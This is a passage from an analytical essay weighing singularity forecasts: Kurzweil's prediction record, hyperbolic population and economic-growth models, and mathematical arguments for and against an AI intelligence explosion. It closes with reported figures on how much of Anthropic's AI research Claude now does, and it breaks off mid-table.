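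Rennie objects that most of the predictions come with so many loopholes that they "border on the unfalsifiable". In a 2005 talk, Kurzweil said that computers would disappear by 2010, embedded in clothing and surroundings, with images written directly onto the retina. Taken literally, this was wrong. If he only meant that phones and other small devices would do much of a computer's work, it was hardly a prediction, since people could already buy BlackBerry and Treo smartphones in 2002. Rennie also cites a dialogue in the 1999 book in which an interviewer from the future tells Kurzweil that new drugs have ended most forms of cancer as a major killer. Kurzweil answers that he wasn't willing to predict that, which left him able to take credit if it happened and disown it if it didn't.

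Rennie is right about how Kurzweil defends his predictions, but he overstates the problem with the predictions themselves. Of the ratings Armstrong's volunteers gave, 88% were on the true or false side, and 59% were plainly true or plainly false. Independent readers can therefore judge these predictions false, and often did. Kurzweil fairly complains that critics pick out a handful of misses and ignore the rest, but this doesn't apply to Armstrong, who graded the whole list.

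It is harder to say whether a score of 42% is good, because nobody recorded what an ordinary well-informed person would have predicted in 1999. Armstrong thinks that even 30% is much better than chance for claims this specific. He calls Kurzweil an "acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment", which seems about right.

The drop from 42% to 24% could mean that Kurzweil is early rather than wrong. *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025), a review for the twentieth anniversary of his 2005 book, reports that many of the failed predictions for 2009 had come true by 2020. Armstrong only suggested this, and apparently nobody has regraded the old list with the same method. If this is true, his predictions may all come true ten years late, which would move the Singularity from 2045 to 2055. Or they may take twice as long as he expects, which would turn the forty years from 2005 into eighty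 and move it to 2085. The predictions for 2009 can't show which is right, because he made them ten years ahead and both possibilities give 2019.

### Machines, devices, bodies and society

Some kinds of prediction did much better than others, so no single delay fits them all. Because Armstrong's totals aren't broken down by subject, this comparison relies on examples, which can suggest a pattern but can't establish a success rate.

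Kurzweil did well at predicting what machines could do. In the 1980s he predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998, and one did in 1997. He expected spoken translation by phone to be common by 2009. The first popular apps appeared only at the end of that year, but the practice is ordinary now. He also expected neural networks to be in wide use by 2019, though few researchers would have agreed in 1999. One commenter on Armstrong's first grading thought the software predictions had turned out much better than those about hardware and biology, and that several had come true only just before 2019.

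The hardware predictions were too optimistic. Kurzweil expected a top supercomputer to perform 20 quadrillion operations a second in 2009, and IBM's Sequoia reached roughly that speed in 2012. His price predictions were further off. He expected a personal machine with the same speed to cost about $6,000 by 2019. *Kurzweil's bad predictions about 2019* (2019) compares this with an Apple desktop costing over $10,000 and finds a shortfall of about a thousandfold. Graphics cards only partly close that gap. *Halfway to the Singularity* finds a hundredfold shortfall for 2023 in Kurzweil's own data, and notes that his 2024 book no longer gives figures for future price-performance. Machines became capable anyway, partly because companies spent enormous sums on data centres instead of waiting for computing power equal to a brain's to cost $1,000.

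Predictions about consumer devices varied the most in accuracy. Kurzweil said that people would mainly use portable computers by 2009, and laptops outsold desktops worldwide for the first time in the third quarter of 2008. But he also expected that in 2019 phone calls would include three-dimensional images projected through displays worn over the eyes, and that a fully convincing artificial sense of touch would be widely available. The volunteers agreed unanimously on only five of the 105 statements for 2019, rating as false five statements about virtual reality or simulated touch.

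Medicine is the clearest failure. In the 1999 book, Kurzweil predicted that life expectancy would exceed 100 by 2019, when the American figure was about 79. In his 2001 essay, he wrote that medicine was adding almost half a year to life expectancy annually and would add more than a year annually within ten years. La Nación's *Es científico, trabajó en Google y predice que en 2029 los humanos* reports his current claim that people regain about four months for each year they live and will regain a full year by 2029. He has thus moved the date from 2011 to 2029 and lowered the starting figure from almost six months to about four. American life expectancy rose by about two years in total between 2000 and 2019.

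This matters for Kurzweil's whole theory because he limits the law of accelerating returns to information technologies. He says that medical progress used to be linear because it came from accidental discoveries, and that medicine became an information technology once researchers had the genome. The cost of reading DNA did fall exponentially for years, but life expectancy did not start rising faster, so better data on the body evidently hasn't been enough.

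Kurzweil predicted in *The Singularity Is Near* that nanotechnology in the 2020s would make almost any physical product from cheap materials. With a little over three years of the decade left, nobody has built a machine that can do this, and scientists still dispute whether physics allows one. Missing this date would affect his later ones too. According to Mediafax's *„Profetul” singularității*, his plan for the 2030s relies mainly on tiny robots that enter the brain through its capillaries, so the million-fold increase in human intelligence he predicts by 2045 depends on related technology.

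Kurzweil predicted that the American economy and stock market would grow without interruption through 2019, but the financial crisis of 2008 ended that growth early. He also expected software to take over instruction in schools by 2009, while teachers looked after motivation and well-being. He predicted that most meetings and teaching would be remote in 2019. That was false in 2019 but arguably became true for a while in 2020, when the pandemic closed offices and schools. The technology had been ready for years, but people had preferred to meet in person.

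Yet the two statements for 2019 that the volunteers rated most accurate were also social. The first was that the human underclass would continue to be an issue. The second was that privacy would remain a major political issue despite strong encryption, with databases recording nearly everything people do. In both, Kurzweil predicted that an old problem would persist. His social predictions were most accurate when he expected little to change, which fits poorly with a forecast of total transformation.

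Predictions about machine capability have turned out better than those about the economy and society, at least when software is compared with social change. Predictions about virtual reality and medicine did about as badly as the social ones. Most of the failed predictions depended on something besides better information processing, such as a new material, a biological result or a new habit.

### Human-level AI by 2029

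Kurzweil's most important open prediction is also about software, and it looks much more plausible in 2026 than when he made it. One recent measure is ARC-AGI-3, a test that puts the player into unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions. People can solve all of them, but when the test came out in March 2026, the best score by a leading AI model was 0.5%. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September with the foundation's standard software, and 99.9% with software that uses OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working memory. The lower figure is the fair comparison with other models. The foundation does not claim that either score amounts to human-level general intelligence, and a set of puzzles can't show whether a system could do most people's jobs.

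Experts give much later dates than 2029, partly because they are answering a harder question. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute (2026) asked its panel when AI would outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100 and, if it did, a median year of 2050. The median for superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, was 2047. The panel answered in April and May, before most of the rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores.

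Kurzweil's own standard is the Turing test, in which a computer must pass for a person in a text conversation. He has a bet with Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, that a computer will pass by 2029. The $20,000 stake will go to the Kurzweil Foundation if one does and to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if none does (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002, *Bet 1*).

The bet is still open, although *AI has passed the Turing test* (Rao, 2026) reports that two language models convinced people they were human. *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* explains that only a test arranged by the Long Now Foundation, which administers the bet, can settle it. Three judges will each interview the computer for two hours and each of three people for two hours, for a total of 24 hours. A system that can chat convincingly for a few minutes could easily fail a hostile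 two-hour interview.

Forecasters nevertheless expect Kurzweil to win. In October 2025, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave an 85% chance that an AI would pass the bet's version of the Turing test before 2030 (Barnett's 2020 question, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*).

In Kurzweil's film about the Singularity, a computer character fails the Turing test in 2029 and passes in 2033. He argues that his forecast would still be essentially correct in that case, since his critics thought he was wrong by decades or centuries. Four years would indeed make little difference to the substance of the forecast. He also predicts that by 2029 people will regain a full year of life expectancy for every year they live. He could win his bet on the Turing test even if death rates hardly changed that year.

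## Whether the long history of growth points to a singularity

Kurzweil, Good and Vinge reasoned mainly about machines. Other forecasters start from the human population and the world economy, whose growth rates have tended to rise over the long run as they got bigger. If that pattern held exactly, it would end in a mathematical singularity. Even if it can't hold that long, a long record of accelerating growth might make another jump in the growth rate more likely.

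### The curve that ended in November 2026

In November 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his University of Illinois colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" in *Science*. A population of fruit flies in a milk bottle follows a logistic curve, because more flies means more competition for food. Von Foerster and his colleagues argued that people differ from flies because they can communicate and work together against nature, so a larger human population might grow faster, along a hyperbola.

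They fitted a curve of this type to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to the 1950s, and got

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the population and t is the year. The exponent is so close to 1 that the population is roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left. Whenever the time left halves, the population doubles. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, gives the doubling times this implies: about 30 years in 1960, five years by 2016 and six months by the end of 2025.

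The table compares the formula, calculated for the middle of each year, with the World Bank estimates in FRED's *Population, Total for World*.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1993 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.9 |
| 2025 | 131 | 8.2 |

For three decades the formula's predictions were, if anything, too low. Stuart Umpleby checked them in a 1987 paper titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The actual population fell below the prediction in 1993, and the gap then widened quickly. By the middle of 2025 the formula predicted growth of 72% a year, while the actual rate was 0.9%.

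The exact day was a joke. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that it was von Foerster's birthday and that his paper gave a margin of five and a half years either way. That margin runs until 2032, but the population cannot get anywhere near the curve by then.

Even that margin was too narrow, because it assumed that the curve had the right form. Mokslas plius' *End of the world in 2026?* lets readers adjust the formula and points out that a date around 2100, with an exponent of 1.17, also fits the old data reasonably well. Scaled to match the actual population of 1960, that version gives 6.3 billion people in 2025 instead of 131 billion. Every curve of this form reaches infinity at some point, so fitting it to the data could determine only the date. The epidemiologist Mark Woolhouse argues in an essay reported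 in Asharq Al-Awsat's *عندما أخطأ العلماء في موعد نهاية العالم* (2026) that the way people build a model determines in advance what results it can give.

Before von Foerster, the historian Henry Adams had also projected a rise to infinity by the 2020s. According to *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), Adams started from the doubling of coal output and wrote in 1909 that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

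### More people, more ideas

Von Foerster and his colleagues offered only a loose reason why bigger populations should grow faster. The economist Michael Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, supplied a mechanism, which works in a loop:

1. Each person has a small chance of coming up with a useful idea, and everyone can use an idea once somebody has had it. Technology therefore improves at a rate proportional to the number of people.
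2. Better technology gets more output from the same land.
3. When output per person rises above subsistence, more children survive, and the population grows until income is back where it started. The larger population then has more ideas.

In his simplest model, output is A × p^α, where A is technology, p is population and α is below 1 because land is fixed and each extra worker adds less. If α is two-thirds, a 1% improvement in technology supports 3% more people at the same income, so the population grows three times as fast as technology. Technology's growth rate is proportional to the population, so the population's growth rate is too, which gives von Foerster's hyperbola with an exponent of exactly 1.

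Kremer tested whether more people means more ideas by comparing societies that had no contact with one another. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and small Flinders Island from the Old World. If the idea was right, the larger regions should have made more progress, and by 1500 they had. The Old World had the most advanced technology and the densest population, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, while the people of Flinders Island had died out. This is good evidence for a link between size and progress, but there are only five cases, and the larger regions also had more plants and animals worth domesticating.

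The third step of the loop matters for how people live. Collins (2013) explains in *Population, technological progress and the evolution of innovative potential* that population growth quickly cancelled out any rise in income that technology produced. For most of the period that the hyperbola describes, growth accelerated while the ordinary person's standard of living hardly changed, so the total alone does not show how most people lived.

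### Richer people had fewer children

The third step is the one that failed. As countries grew richer, parents had fewer children instead of more. The average number of children per woman worldwide fell from 5.07 in 1965 to 2.24 in 2025, according to StatisticsTimes' *Demographics of World*. Population growth stayed near 2.1% a year from 1963 to 1971 and has more than halved since. The United Nations expects the population to peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then decline slowly, as Onmanorama's *world population to peak by 2080s* (2024) reports.

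The world has moved far off the hyperbolic curve. On a hyperbola with an exponent of 1, the number of years left until the singularity equals one divided by the growth rate. In 1965 the growth rate implied 48 years. If the hyperbola had continued, that number would have fallen by one every year, but by 2025 it had risen to 109.

Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster didn't allow for people choosing to have fewer children. That is true of the formula but a little unfair to the paper, which recommended cutting the average family to just over two children, close to the current world average. MacEachern, in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, reads the paper as a product of cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves, in which von Foerster was a leading figure. On this reading, he wanted people to limit their numbers deliberately before growth got out of control.

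People's response to the forecast can explain only part of its failure. Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they’re wrong* (2026), a report from a conference held in Vienna to mark the day, describes warnings about acid rain and the ozone layer that prompted governments to act. Some governments also tried to limit population, and Asharq Al-Awsat recalls forced sterilisation in South Asia and China's one-child policy. But fertility fell steeply in countries such as Brazil that never used coercion.

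Technology kept improving after the loop broke, since the population was still growing and a rising share of it worked in research. But higher output no longer automatically led to more people with ideas, so growth no longer had that reason to accelerate. This gives some support to critics of singularity forecasts, because a feedback loop that had apparently run for thousands of years ended without anything running out, for a reason the growth model had omitted.

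### How good the ancient data are

The argument so far depends on growth having accelerated smoothly for thousands of years. The economist DeLong (1998), who estimated world output back to prehistory, reports Kremer's finding that population growth was roughly proportional to population until 1950. DeLong's own population figures allow a rough check. The last column of the table below divides the growth rate by the typical population of the period, in billions, and would be constant if Kremer's rule held exactly. The last two rows use the figures from FRED.

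| Period | Population (millions) | Growth per year | Growth per billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000–1000 BC | 4 to 50 | 0.03% | 2.0% |
| 1000 BC–AD 1 | 50 to 170 | 0.12% | 1.3% |
| 1–1000 | 170 to 265 | 0.04% | 0.21% |
| 1000–1500 | 265 to 425 | 0.09% | 0.28% |
| 1500–1750 | 425 to 720 | 0.21% | 0.38% |
| 1750–1850 | 720 to 1,200 | 0.51% | 0.55% |
| 1900–1950 | 1,800 to 2,500 | 0.66% | 0.31% |
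| 1960–1970 | 3,022 to 3,680 | 2.0% | 0.59% |
| 2024–2025 | 8,141 to 8,215 | 0.9% | 0.11% |

Between AD 1 and 1970, the last column varies about threefold while the population grows more than twentyfold, so the rule is a decent approximation for that period. It fits poorly before AD 1. The population also grew more slowly in the first millennium AD than in the millennium before, even though there were many more people. A defender of the rule can blame plagues and the fall of empires, but a thousand years is a long time for an accelerating trend to reverse.

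Ben Garfinkel, then a colleague of Armstrong's at the Future of Humanity Institute, raised this kind of objection in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020). He argued that the population figures for most of history are little better than guesses. He also argued that they don't fit one smooth hyperbola better than a rival account, in which growth was slow for thousands of years without any clear upward trend and then rose sharply around the Industrial Revolution. On the rival account, the acceleration was a particular event with its own causes, and there is no long-run law to project forward.

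The datasets also look more independent than they are. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) notes that the economic historian Angus Maddison drew heavily on a 1978 atlas by McEvedy and Jones for all his estimates before 1500. Hanson (2000) reports that Kremer and DeLong used the same atlas. An error in the atlas would therefore show up in all their results.

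DeLong's estimates of ancient output are also partly derived from population figures. He had no records of income for most of history, so he took a relation between income and population growth that seems to hold between about 1850 and 1950 and applied it to earlier periods. Finding the same acceleration in both output and population therefore adds little to finding it in population alone.

David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), written for the foundation Open Philanthropy, fits a model to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC. Von Foerster had treated history as a fixed curve with errors scattered around it. In Roodman's model, chance affects the path itself, so a plague or a lucky run of inventions changes the starting point for later growth. The model allows growth to speed up, stay steady or slow down as the economy gets bigger, and Roodman estimated which from the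 data. He found acceleration, with a median date of 2047 for output to reach infinity.

The model's median date of 2047 is only two years after Kurzweil's and comes from entirely different data. But it assumes the model is right, so it leaves out the chance that Garfinkel's rival account is better. Growth since the 1960s has also been slower than the model predicts. Roodman doesn't believe output will become infinite. He treats the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable over the long run than steady exponential growth would suggest, and thinks this instability could lead to collapse as well as explosion.

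### Separate eras instead of one curve

Hanson, who questioned Vinge about growth in the 1998 debate, used much the same data but saw three eras of roughly exponential growth, with short transitions between them, rather than one accelerating curve. In his 2008 essay *Economics of the Singularity*, he estimates that the foraging economy doubled about every 225,000 years and the farming economy about every 900 years, and that the industrial economy now doubles about every 15 years. The farming economy therefore grew about 250 times as fast as the foraging economy, and the industrial economy grows about 60 times as fast as the farming economy did.

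If another transition brought a similar speed-up, the economy would double every three weeks to three months. Hanson suggests the cause could be machines that can do nearly all human work. Factories can make machines quickly, but raising and educating a worker takes about twenty years, so labour holds back growth. If machines did the work, the workforce could grow as fast as factories could build them.

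The theory of separate eras explains the last sixty years better than the hyperbola does, since it predicts steady growth in the middle of an era. As a forecast, though, it relies on only two transitions, in which growth sped up by factors of 60 and 250. Two cases provide very little evidence about whether there will be a third or how large it would be, and Hanson described his own inference as weak. His reasoning about labour does not depend on the growth rates of foragers and is worth taking seriously without them.

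The statistician Cosma Shalizi concluded from the same break in history that the Singularity was over. In a 2010 blog post, *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone*, he identified it with the Industrial Revolution and dated its end to 1918. He argued that technology had grown in ways nobody could predict, that railways and telegraphs had removed old limits of distance, and that people had come to live inside vast, inhuman systems for processing information, such as markets and bureaucracies.

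The post is partly a joke, but it offers a useful comparison. By most measures of ordinary life, the change from a farming society to an industrial one was enormous. It also took more than a century, it reached some countries generations before others, and people afterwards still married, raised children and went to work. If AI brought a change of that size and speed, it would be historic but still fall well short of what Kurzweil describes. Hanson would reply that the transition to industry was quick compared with the 900 years a farming economy took to double, so a transition out of the industrial era might take only a few years.

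### Restarting the loop with machines

If growth stopped accelerating because output no longer produced more people, another way of turning output into ideas might make it accelerate again. In *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2019) argues that AI could do this. A company that wanted more researchers could buy computers to run them. Their ideas would raise output, which could fund more researchers. Alexander warns that the post is "very speculative" (audio version, SSC Podcast, 2019) and credits most of the good ideas to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher.

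This version of the loop depends on several assumptions rather than on population estimates for the Bronze Age. AI has to take over the whole job of producing useful ideas, including the experiments. If people still do some essential part, their number still limits how fast ideas are produced. Society has to keep spending its extra output on more machine researchers, which it won't do if people prefer to consume it or if chips and electricity become scarce. And the number of researchers has to grow faster than useful ideas become harder to find.

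All three conditions affect how much the growth rate of output rises each time output doubles. In the original loop, the growth rate doubled too. The next table shows how long an economy growing at 3% a year would take to reach explosive growth (30% a year) under weaker versions of the loop. These are calculations from the equation for hyperbolic growth, not forecasts.

| When output doubles, the growth rate | Years until 30% growth | Years until infinity |
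|---|---|---|
| doubles | 30 | 33 |
| rises by half | 51 | 57 |
| rises by a quarter | 93 | 104 |
| rises by a tenth | 218 | 242 |
| stays the same | never | never |

Someone who accepts that AI will restart the loop can therefore still expect growth to stay below 30% for the rest of the century, if each doubling of output adds only a quarter to the growth rate. We can't tell from the history of population which row applies, because that depends on how quickly machines will produce ideas and more machines, and the history only covers how quickly people produced ideas and children.

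Forecasters who expect a fast change would object to starting at 3% growth. A new generation of people takes decades to grow up, but a company can copy a trained AI system as soon as it has the hardware to run it. The number of researchers could then jump within a few years, and the loop would start from a much higher growth rate. If growth started at 10%, the economy in the second row would reach 30% growth in about 11 years instead of 51.

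## Whether machines that improve machines speed up without limit

Good didn't say how much better each machine in his intelligence explosion would be than the last, or how long each would take to build. Depending on both, self-improvement could lead to an explosion, settle into steady growth or slow to a stop.

### The self-improvement equation

The simplest way to write the argument down is to let A stand for AI capability and to assume that the speed at which it rises depends only on the level it has already reached:

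dA/dt = kA^r

The left side is the capability gained per year, k sets the overall pace, and r describes how returns change as A grows. If r is 1, growth is exponential. If r is above 1, growth is hyperbolic and approaches a mathematical singularity. If r is below 1, the percentage growth rate falls as A rises.

The table sets k = 1 and starts with A = 1. It is arithmetic, not a forecast.

| Year | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
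|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 6.3 | 10.5 | 20 | 98 |
| 4 | 9 | 19 | 55 | 3,125 |
| 5 | 12 | 32 | 148 | no finite value |

A value of r below 1 makes the change slower but not necessarily smaller. Capability still rises a thousandfold, but this takes 15 years if r is 0.8 and 61 years if r is 0.5, compared with 7 years if r is 1. The total change would be smaller only if growth also reached a limit, and this equation doesn't include one.

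### What determines r

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, derives r from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how researchers improve technology:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1 − β)

L is the number of researchers, and δ is how productive each one is. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ is 0.7, twice as many researchers get only 1.6 times as much done. The exponent β allows for ideas growing harder to find. If β is 0.5, the percentage growth rate that a fixed team can achieve falls by 29% each time A doubles.

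With a fixed number of human researchers, any β above zero makes percentage growth slow down. If AI does the research, better AI also means more researchers. Ord follows recent economic models in using A for the efficiency of AI, meaning the amount of work it does with a given amount of computing power. The number of AI researchers is then L = C × A, where C is computing power. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

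dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1 + λ − β)

If computing power stays fixed, this is the self-improvement equation with r = 1 + λ − β. Growth speeds up if λ is larger than β, because the extra researchers then more than make up for ideas getting harder to find. With λ at 0.7, a β of 0.5 gives r = 1.2 and a β of 0.9 gives r = 0.8. After five years, the table shows infinity for r = 1.2 and 32 for r = 0.8.

The derivation assumes that AI does all of the research, and it describes AI workers growing in number, not in intelligence. Ord calls this a labour explosion. He points out that the models leave out intelligence itself, and thinks the result may be a lower bound because AI could also work on its own intelligence. Good was imagining a mind far more capable than any person's. A million extra researchers of ordinary ability might achieve as much as one such mind, or they might mostly get in each other's way.

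### Very fast growth without a singularity

In the simple equation, any growth faster than exponential ends in a mathematical singularity. Ord shows that this comes from the choice of formula. Each small gain in capability takes a time equal to the size of the gain divided by the current speed. If these times, added up from the starting level to infinity, have a finite total, that total gives the date of the singularity. With dA/dt = A log A, the percentage growth rate keeps rising, but the total is infinite, so there is no singularity. If A started at 2, it would reach about 5 × 10⁴⁴ after five years and would still be finite on every later date.

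This is the double-exponential growth that Kurzweil claims for information technology. In a 2003 exchange with Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec, Kurzweil preferred this formula to one that goes to infinity, because he could not see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

The time each round of improvement takes is a more practical obstacle. Engineers, or the AI systems that replace them, have to design, train and test a new system before it can help build the next one. If every round takes the same time, only a finite number fit in before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so a mathematical singularity is impossible however large the gains become. Suppose A grows by A² each round. Starting from 1, it goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. The matching continuous equation, dA/dt = A², reaches infinity in the time the first round takes, because in it,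 every improvement takes effect at once.

A singularity therefore requires the rounds to shrink towards zero quickly enough that infinitely many fit into a finite time. Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, gave an example in 1985. If AIs do the research, and each round doubles the speed of the chips they run on, the first round might take two years, the next one year, the next six months, and so on. They would finish infinitely many rounds within four years.

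Ord thinks rounds are very unlikely to become that short. A successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines could take decades to design, and a better way to train models takes months. An AI can redesign the software tools around it in seconds, but those tools are a small part of what makes it good at research, so the gains would soon run out. Once the rounds stop getting shorter, a constant percentage gain per round gives exponential growth again, at a higher rate. For example, if each round makes AI 20% more capable, cutting a round from a year to a month raises growth from 1.2-fold to 8.9-fold a year.

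Ord therefore considers it plausible that an explosion would start from exponential growth at human speed, accelerate for a while, and settle into exponential growth at machine speed before levelling off. It could level off because training data run out, because neural networks or silicon chips reach their limits, or because the first system has a flaw that later ones inherit. Any of these could happen well below the limits of intelligence. The change could still be large without growth becoming infinite. Ord says that AI that made research ten times as fast would bring a decade of progress every year, even if the shape of the curve stayed the same.

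### How fast chip research gets harder

The size of β has to come from evidence. In "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb compared the growth rates of various technologies with the research effort behind them. They divided research spending by the wages of skilled workers to get an effective number of researchers, then divided each technology's growth rate by that number to get research productivity. If ideas were not getting harder to find, a constant number of researchers could keep growth constant.

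The best-known result is for computer chips, where research productivity fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, halving about every ten years (Thorstad 2024, *Against the singularity hypothesis*). Moore's law held because the industry kept increasing its research effort. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) notes that Bloom and his colleagues found the same pattern in a range of industries, products and firms, but adds that progress can still accelerate if enough people work in parallel and share their results.

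An eighteenfold fall sounds like strong evidence against an intelligence explosion, but chips also improved enormously over those years. Doubling every two years for 43 years multiplies the number of transistors by about three million. Each doubling therefore needed only about 14% more research effort than the one before. If λ is 1, β is the logarithm of 18 divided by the logarithm of three million, or about 0.2. That would make r about 1.8. (A smaller λ lowers the estimate of β in proportion, so r stays above 1.)

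If AI could do all the work of chip research, and the number of AI researchers grew in proportion to the number of transistors, that growth would easily outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. Those are big assumptions, since the work includes building factories, and doubling the transistors wouldn't necessarily double the number of AI researchers. But the chip figures by themselves show only that a fixed team couldn't sustain steady growth.

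Extra research effort has produced less in other fields. Thorstad cites a study of farming in rich countries, where research spending rose by more than 60% after inflation between 1971 and 1991 while growth in crop yields fell by 15%. β evidently differs a great deal between fields, and self-improvement depends on its value in AI research.

### Thorstad's case against Chalmers

The philosopher David Chalmers gave Good's argument a more careful form in 2010. In outline, it runs:

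1. People will build AI about as intelligent as they are.
2. A more intelligent system is better at designing intelligent systems, in at least the same proportion.
3. Such systems will go through many rounds of designing better ones, and the proportion will hold throughout.
4. The result will be a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

Thorstad accepts the first step for the sake of argument and disputes the claims about growth. Chalmers supports the second step by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He considers the difference in their design abilities relatively small, but says it led Turing to design a computer and the average person to design nothing important. Thorstad answers that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when easy ideas were still plentiful. He adds that the comparison confuses intelligence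 with the ability to design machines, since some of Turing's contemporaries were surely more intelligent but could not have designed a computer.

The third step matters most because small shortfalls compound. If every system is 10% more intelligent than the last, intelligence rises a thousandfold in 73 rounds. But suppose each percentage gain is only nine-tenths of the one before, so the gains are 10%, 9%, 8.1% and so on. Every machine is still better than its designer, as Good's premise requires, but there is no explosion because intelligence never exceeds 2.7 times its starting level.

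Thorstad gives five reasons to expect such a shortfall. The first is that sustained growth at an exponential or faster rate is an extraordinary claim, so it needs extraordinary evidence. That is fair for hyperbolic growth, which seldom lasts, but less persuasive for exponential growth in computing. By his own figures, the number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022.

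He also argues that ideas grow harder to find for any researcher, because the difficulty lies in the problem. Replacing people with machines wouldn't lower β, but it could greatly increase the number of researchers. The two sides disagree about whether the growing difficulty or the added researchers would have the larger effect. He acknowledges that some models of explosive growth already include falling research productivity.

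Physical limits are another reason to doubt that the speed-up would continue indefinitely. Thorstad points out that the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and that a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. But AI can also improve without new chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) reports that better methods cut the training needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 in seven years. Efficiency must have a limit too, but nobody knows how close it is.

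The objection from bottlenecks is harder to answer. If a process has ten steps of equal length and nine become instantaneous, the whole process is only ten times as fast. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that people at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, already cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it. AI may take over the reviewing as well, but then some other step will be the slowest. Such bottlenecks limit the speed-up, but a tenfold limit would still allow very fast progress.

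Thorstad's last reason is that intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than computing power. He cites a study by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential growth in computing brought only linear gains in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and the search for oil. He also doubts that anyone would call today's computers 33 million times as intelligent as those of 1972.

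Ord, writing about claims of this kind in general, explains that the chess result depends on the scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic. Every 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, so a steady rise in rating is also an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Neither scale is the true measure of intelligence, which weakens both Thorstad's argument and any claim that intelligence is growing exponentially. A more useful measure is how much extra research a better AI gets done.

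Thorstad also criticises the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* models AI's rate of improvement as the design effort applied to it divided by the difficulty of improving it. To get hyperbolic growth, Bostrom assumes that the difficulty falls as AI improves. He supports this with an illustration based on Moore's law, in which capability doubles every 18 months with constant effort. But the effort behind Moore's law rose eighteenfold.

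Thorstad is right that Chalmers and Bostrom don't establish an intelligence explosion, but his reasons don't rule one out. Ord shows that returns measured over a limited range can't settle what happens beyond it unless we already know the shape of the whole curve. This applies to arguments from diminishing returns as much as to Turing's argument.

### Whether intelligence can grow apart from its surroundings

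François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the first ARC test, objects to the idea of intelligence that the argument relies on. In a 2017 essay, "The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion", he argued that intelligence depends on a body, an environment, other people, and a culture's language and tools, as well as a brain. A human brain that grew up without these would achieve very little. Improving only the brain, or the program, should therefore soon stop helping. Chollet added that science already improves itself, since its results become tools for more science, and that its progress has been roughly steady even though the number of scientists has grown enormously.

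But surroundings can also improve. People today can do far more than people 10,000 years ago with much the same brains, because each generation added to what it inherited. AI systems already learn from a large part of that inheritance, and they can write new tools for themselves and one another. AI research also depends mostly on digital surroundings, such as code, data, computing power and test results. Chollet's objection is therefore stronger against a single program that rewrites itself in isolation than against a company running thousands of AI systems that do research.

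It is also stronger outside computing. Much recent progress comes from training AI on problems with answers that a computer can check, such as mathematics and code. An AI can't learn from surroundings that give it no feedback on whether it was right, and Ord notes that its performance there might level off even with unlimited computing power.

### How much AI research AI now does

In 2026 AI companies began to publish figures on how much their own systems contribute to AI research. The most detailed is Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, which uses a six-level scale from the research organisation Epoch AI. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development as of August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of the work from a general instruction while a person supervises. It leads or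 works closely with people on more than 90% of the work, but does none of the measured work entirely on its own.

The index depends heavily on Claude's judgement. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic compiled about 15,000 tasks from internal records of July 2026 and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded the level of automation. Nobody outside the company has reported checking the grades.

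The other figures also come from companies or from what workers say about themselves:

| Measure | Result | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Code shipped per engineer | 8 times the 2021–2025 average | Anthropic |
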